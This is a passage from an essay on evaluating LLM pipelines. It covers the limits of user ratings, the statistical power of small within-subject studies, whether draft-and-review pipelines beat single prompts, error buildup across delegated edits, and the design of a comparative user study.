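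People who saw the two-feature formula best predicted its output. But the formula badly overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices, but not in a third, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. The effect returned in the fourth, but it largely disappeared for people who were warned that the flat was unusual. This suggests that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the flat itself.

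The finding may not apply to pipelines, because they show intermediate results for the case at hand rather than a general formula. But users could still plausibly overlook omissions. Someone busy checking how a pipeline cleaned the ratings of Nivea products may not think about which products are missing.

More recent work suggests that ratings are least informative when the display is misleading. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people learn to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. A heatmap marked the part of the curve that determined the answer, and the researchers shifted it to cover between 100% and 55% of the right region. People shown fully accurate heatmaps predicted 69% of the decisions correctly, while those shown the least accurate ones predicted 52.5%, barely better than guessing. Yet 37% of the people with the least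 accurate heatmaps still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with accurate ones.

Ratings correlated with prediction accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully accurate, and even then only modestly (0.28 to 0.43). Baer and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs confirmation. If it holds up, it also gives reason to doubt users' ratings of pipelines, because a checklist that the model doesn't use when it writes the answer misleads users in much the same way as a misplaced heatmap.

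Ratings can also miss a real benefit. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found that explanations people could act on significantly improved their scores, but survey ratings showed no significant differences. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found only a weak correlation between satisfaction and test performance. Ratings and performance do sometimes agree. In Zhou and colleagues' study of mathematics solutions, the graph had both the highest clarity rating and the highest rate of error detection. But without a performance test, a reader can't tell whether a study's ratings match performance.

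### What a study of 20 people can detect

In a within-subject study, researchers can measure the size of an effect as a standardised difference:

d = average difference between the two systems ÷ standard deviation of the individual differences

The following table gives the smallest d that a study has an 80% chance of detecting with an ordinary paired t-test at the usual 5% threshold:

| Participants | Smallest d |
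| --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.66 |
| 34 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.30 |
| 199 | 0.20 |

Wu and colleagues' study had 20 participants. Given how much their transparency ratings varied, a d of 0.66 corresponds to a difference of roughly 1.1 to 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, depending on how strongly participants' two ratings were correlated. The study would probably have missed a true difference of half a point, which would still matter to a designer.

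If the true effect size is d = 0.3, a study of 20 people has about a one in four chance of a significant result. Such a study will therefore usually find no significant difference, even though one system is somewhat better. To show that two systems are about equally good, researchers have to rule out differences large enough to matter.

Baer and colleagues did this by deciding in advance that a loss of 10 percentage points in accuracy would matter. Two of their comparisons had no significant difference, but they support different conclusions:

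| Accuracy of heatmaps compared | Difference in correct predictions | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% and 100% | −6.6 points | −14.8 to +1.7 | Can't tell |
| 55% and 70% | −1.9 points | −7.0 to +3.2 | No loss as large as 10 points |

Reporting only the p-values would have made the two results look alike. None of the small pipeline studies described above reports a test of this kind, so for most of their null results on accuracy or time, we can't tell whether there was an effect.

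Small samples also distort positive results. With 20 people, d has to be at least 0.47 in the sample to reach significance. If the true value is 0.3, every significant result in the expected direction will overstate it by more than half. Large gaps in first studies, including those in Wu and colleagues' ratings, may therefore be smaller in repeat studies with more people.

A study with few participants can get more precise results by measuring each of them many times. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) was a randomised trial with only 16 developers, but they completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI tools, although the developers estimated afterwards that the tools had sped them up. Having many tasks reduced the noise in each developer's results but didn't make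 the 16 developers more representative of developers in general.

### What small studies are good for

Small studies are much better at discovering problems than at measuring how common they are. If a difficulty affects one user in five, a study of 12 people has a 93% chance of including at least one person who has it. Four of the 20 participants in Wu and colleagues' study couldn't tell how a change would affect the final result. This shows that the problem exists, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of users who have it runs from about 8% to 42%.

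By watching users closely, researchers found that people avoid editing early steps for fear of losing later repairs, and that they give a web agent three tasks at once when it can do only one. A large survey might have missed these problems, because researchers can only write questions about difficulties they have thought of. Designers can use such findings to decide what to fix, even without a test of statistical significance.

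However, watching people closely may change what they do. Buçinca and colleagues also had 11 people think aloud while they judged plates of food. Eight preferred the pictures, whereas most people who had made the same decisions online preferred the ingredients. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made participants pay more attention to them. The 11 were mostly graduate students, which could also explain the difference. If thinking aloud does make people more careful, the participants who did so in the chaining and data-analysis studies may have checked the steps more thoroughly than they would at work.

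### Does splitting a task still improve the output?

With models from 2025 and 2026, whether a pipeline beats a single prompt depends on the task, and a better single prompt can sometimes do as well. In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, Ning, Li and Yu (2026) studied a common two-step pipeline in which one model drafts an answer and a stronger model reviews it. The reviewer may do better than the first model simply because it can solve the problem itself, so the researchers also had it answer without a draft. In another version, it reviewed a draft that had the form of an answer but no useful content.

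| Test | Reviewer | No draft | Real draft | Empty draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate science questions | GPT-5-mini | 76.3% | 79.3% | 74.7% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 89.9% | 87.4% | 90.4% |
| Expert questions in many fields | GPT-5-mini | 17.5% | 20.2% | 18.4% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 41.7% | 37.5% | 39.9% |
| Competitive programming | GPT-5-mini | 61.1% | 83.9% | 87.0% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% | 78.1% | 86.0% |

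On the two sets of multiple-choice questions, the pipeline did slightly better than a direct answer with one reviewer and slightly worse with the other. On programming problems, it did better by 23 percentage points with one reviewer and 35 with the other. But both reviewers did better still with the empty draft, so the large gain on programming didn't come from anything the first model had worked out. The empty draft is a placeholder supplied by ordinary code, so that version needs only one model call. Ning and colleagues think the placeholder helps the model produce a complete program that handles its input and output properly.

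This is a good reason to be careful with any comparison between a chain and a single prompt, since the result depends heavily on how good that prompt is. An extra step can also make answers much less accurate. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that GPT-4o-mini reviewed the science answers of the much stronger Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 57.6%.

These pipelines review a finished answer, while the chain for Alex's feedback divides the work into parts, so their results don't transfer directly to it. Bu and colleagues' mathematics pipelines also divided the work, but a single call was more accurate, even with gemma-4-12B. I found no similar comparison between pipelines and single calls for the strongest models of 2026, or for the friendly-paragraph and flashcard tasks in the first chaining study.

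Errors can also build up as work passes through many calls. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields. In each round, the model made a substantial edit and then reversed it in a separate call, so a perfect model would return the original document. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into one file per category, then merged the files back in date order.

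The three best models preserved 94% to 97% of the content after one round, but 71.5% to 80.9% after ten rounds (20 calls). Most of the loss came from occasional severe failures, in which at least 10 percentage points disappeared in a single round. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models more often altered it, which is probably harder for a reader to notice.

Few people would ask for an edit and its reversal ten times in a row, so the exact losses don't predict what would happen in an office. Models are also improving quickly on this test. After 20 calls, GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content, while GPT-5.4, released about 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, preserved 71.5%.

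### Why inspection could still be worthwhile

A pipeline can be worth using even if it no longer produces better output by itself, because users may be able to correct more of its errors. Let a be the share of outputs that are right before anyone checks them, r the share of wrong outputs that users repair, and s the share of right outputs that users spoil. The share that is right after checking is:

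a + (1 − a)r − as

Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, a single call gets 920 right and a pipeline gets 900 right. Users who see only the single call's final answers repair 10% of its errors and spoil 0.5% of its correct answers, which leaves about 923 right. Users who can see and edit the pipeline's steps repair 40% of its errors and spoil 1% of its correct answers, which leaves 931 right, about eight more than the single call.

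These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If users of the pipeline spoiled 3% of its correct answers, they would end up with 913 right, fewer than with the single call. The risk that editing lowers accuracy also grows as models improve. If a pipeline gets 990 of 1,000 answers right, users who fix 40% of the errors and spoil 1% of the correct answers would fix four and spoil about ten. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had a similar problem when they edited a correct plan for setting alarms.

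People may still want to inspect a pipeline that good. An accountant, for instance, has to know which rows a total includes before signing it off. Intermediate results also make automatic checks possible. In the ledger example, ordinary code could compare the number of entries and the total amount before and after each step, and alert the user only if either changes. Laban and colleagues' results suggest that such alerts could be valuable, since most of the damage occurred in a few steps. But nobody inspected the documents in their simulation, so it doesn't show how many failures people would catch.

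### A study that would separate the effects

To separate the effects of a pipeline interface's different features, researchers could take Ning and colleagues' approach and add versions between a single call and a fully editable pipeline:

| Version | What runs | What the user sees | What the user can edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single call | One prompt | Final answer | Final answer |
| Hidden steps | The pipeline | Final answer | Final answer |
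| Read-only steps | The pipeline | Every step and the final answer | Final answer |
| Editable steps | The pipeline | Every step and the final answer | Every step and the final answer |

Each version differs from the one above it in a single respect. The total advantage of editable steps over a single call is then the sum of three differences:

(hidden − single) + (read-only − hidden) + (editable − read-only)

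These user studies measure the effects of dividing the task, showing the steps and making them editable. Measuring the effect of dividing the task requires few, if any, participants, because the user's screen looks the same whether or not the task is divided. Researchers could run both systems on several hundred tasks and have judges compare the answers without knowing which system produced them.

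For the other two differences, everyone should start from the same recorded outputs, as in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, where participants saw the same flats and, for nearly all the flats, the same predictions. The layout and the time allowed for each task should also be the same, so that people who can see the steps don't do better merely because they spend longer.

About half the outputs should contain a planted error, and the errors should be of several kinds. Zhou and colleagues drew on a set of solutions with nine types of error, including wrong calculations and missing steps. In the feedback example, the researchers could make the split step misstate one of Alex's problems in some tasks and omit one in others. This would show whether visible steps help with omissions or only with mistakes that appear on the screen.

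The researchers would need a score that combines how often people flag faulty outputs with how often they wrongly flag correct ones. One standard measure is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of faulty outputs that people flag, F is the share of correct outputs they flag, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A group that flags 90% of faulty outputs and 40% of correct ones has a d′ of 1.53. A group that flags 70% of faulty outputs and 10% of correct ones has a d′ of 1.81, so it is better at telling faulty outputs from correct ones even though it catches fewer errors.

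Participants would then try to correct what they had flagged, and the software would record whether the model followed each edit. This record would distinguish people who chose the wrong repair from people whose repair the model didn't follow. A prediction test should come last, so that it doesn't prompt people to study the steps during the earlier tasks. It would show whether people who could edit the steps predicted the effects of new edits better than people who could only read them.

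Such a study could be done with about 220 people in three groups, fewer than the 248 who took part in He and colleagues' experiment on editing plans. Detecting an increase from 50% to 60% in the share of errors caught, with 80% power, takes about 385 independent judgements of faulty outputs per group. Judgements by the same person aren't independent, because some people are more careful than others. If each person judges ten faulty outputs and the correlation between the same person's judgements is 0.1, each group needs about 730 judgements, or 73 people.
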